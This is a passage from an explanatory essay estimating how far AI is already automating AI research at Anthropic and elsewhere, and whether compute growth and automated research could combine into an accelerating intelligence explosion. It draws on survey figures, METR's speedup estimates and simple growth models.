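The efficiency estimate has almost no margin for error. It measures research effort by counting staff, which ignores the help they already get from AI. If AI had raised each researcher's output by 20% a year, effort would have grown 2.8-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the return would fall to about 0.88. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it is no evidence against the bottleneck objection.

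### How much research AI does now

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Tadepalli explains that the company divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated each one.

This figure doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If every advance still requires the other 74% of the work, and people do that work at the same speed, research can become at most 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if researchers already spent much of their time waiting for experiments, and larger if AI also sped up the tasks that people still supervise closely.

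The amount of code is also a poor measure of productivity. The Decoder reports that Anthropic called its eightfold rise in code per developer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output fourfold, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

People can also speed up their work more than they increase its value. In a survey of technical staff published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Someone who makes three charts instead of one because charts have become easy to make may not learn three times as much.

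Even a real rise in researchers' productivity speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic thought that doubling progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. If both estimates are extended as power laws, a tenfold gain in labour would speed up progress 2.7-fold on Redwood's guess and 1.5-fold on Anthropic's. Much of that difference depends on how much researchers need more computing power.

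METR avoided some of these problems by measuring the models themselves in the study that found progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. METR's tentative guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. This is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up research without a matching increase in spending on training.

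METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed funding, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing, though not fast enough to explain the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the measured speed-up falls from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from all developers. According to Globaia, METR also found that most of the gain came from AI assisting people, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Chan and colleagues think that the gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

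### How funding comes back in

Even an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would depend on the past funding that bought them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that AI will eventually design its own successors, but only if it has "enough compute".

Funding also affects how soon full automation arrives. Suppose it requires a thousandfold gain from larger training runs and better algorithms. At the rates given earlier, 4.5-fold a year from training compute and threefold from algorithms, that would take about 2.7 years. If training runs stopped growing, it would take 6.3 years with algorithms still improving threefold a year, and probably longer, because researchers would have less computing power for finding better ones.

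After full automation, steady investment could matter even if r were below 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and experiments are not a bottleneck. If the number of chips is fixed, progress slows. If the number of chips doubles every year, software eventually doubles every three months, because research effort doubles five times a year, once from new chips and four times from better software. With human researchers whose effort doubled every year, software would double only every 15 months. Automation would therefore make software grow five times as fast, but the growth rate would then level off.

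The two loops together could also accelerate even if neither could alone. The next table assumes that research effort is two-thirds computing power and one-third labour, and that r is 1.4. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates if effort rises by more than about 0.71% for each 1% improvement in AI.

| Who does the research | Extra chips when AI improves by 1% | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|
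| AI | none | 0.33% |
| A fixed number of people | 0.5% | 0.33% |
| AI | 0.5% | 0.83% |

In the last row, the new chips run more experiments and more automated researchers, so the combined effect is larger than the sum of the other two effects. Eth and Davidson also expect hardware to keep improving in practice, which would make an explosion more likely than their fixed-chip argument suggests.

This combination works only while the supply of chips can keep up. Once it can't, each improvement increases effort by less and less, and progress stops accelerating.
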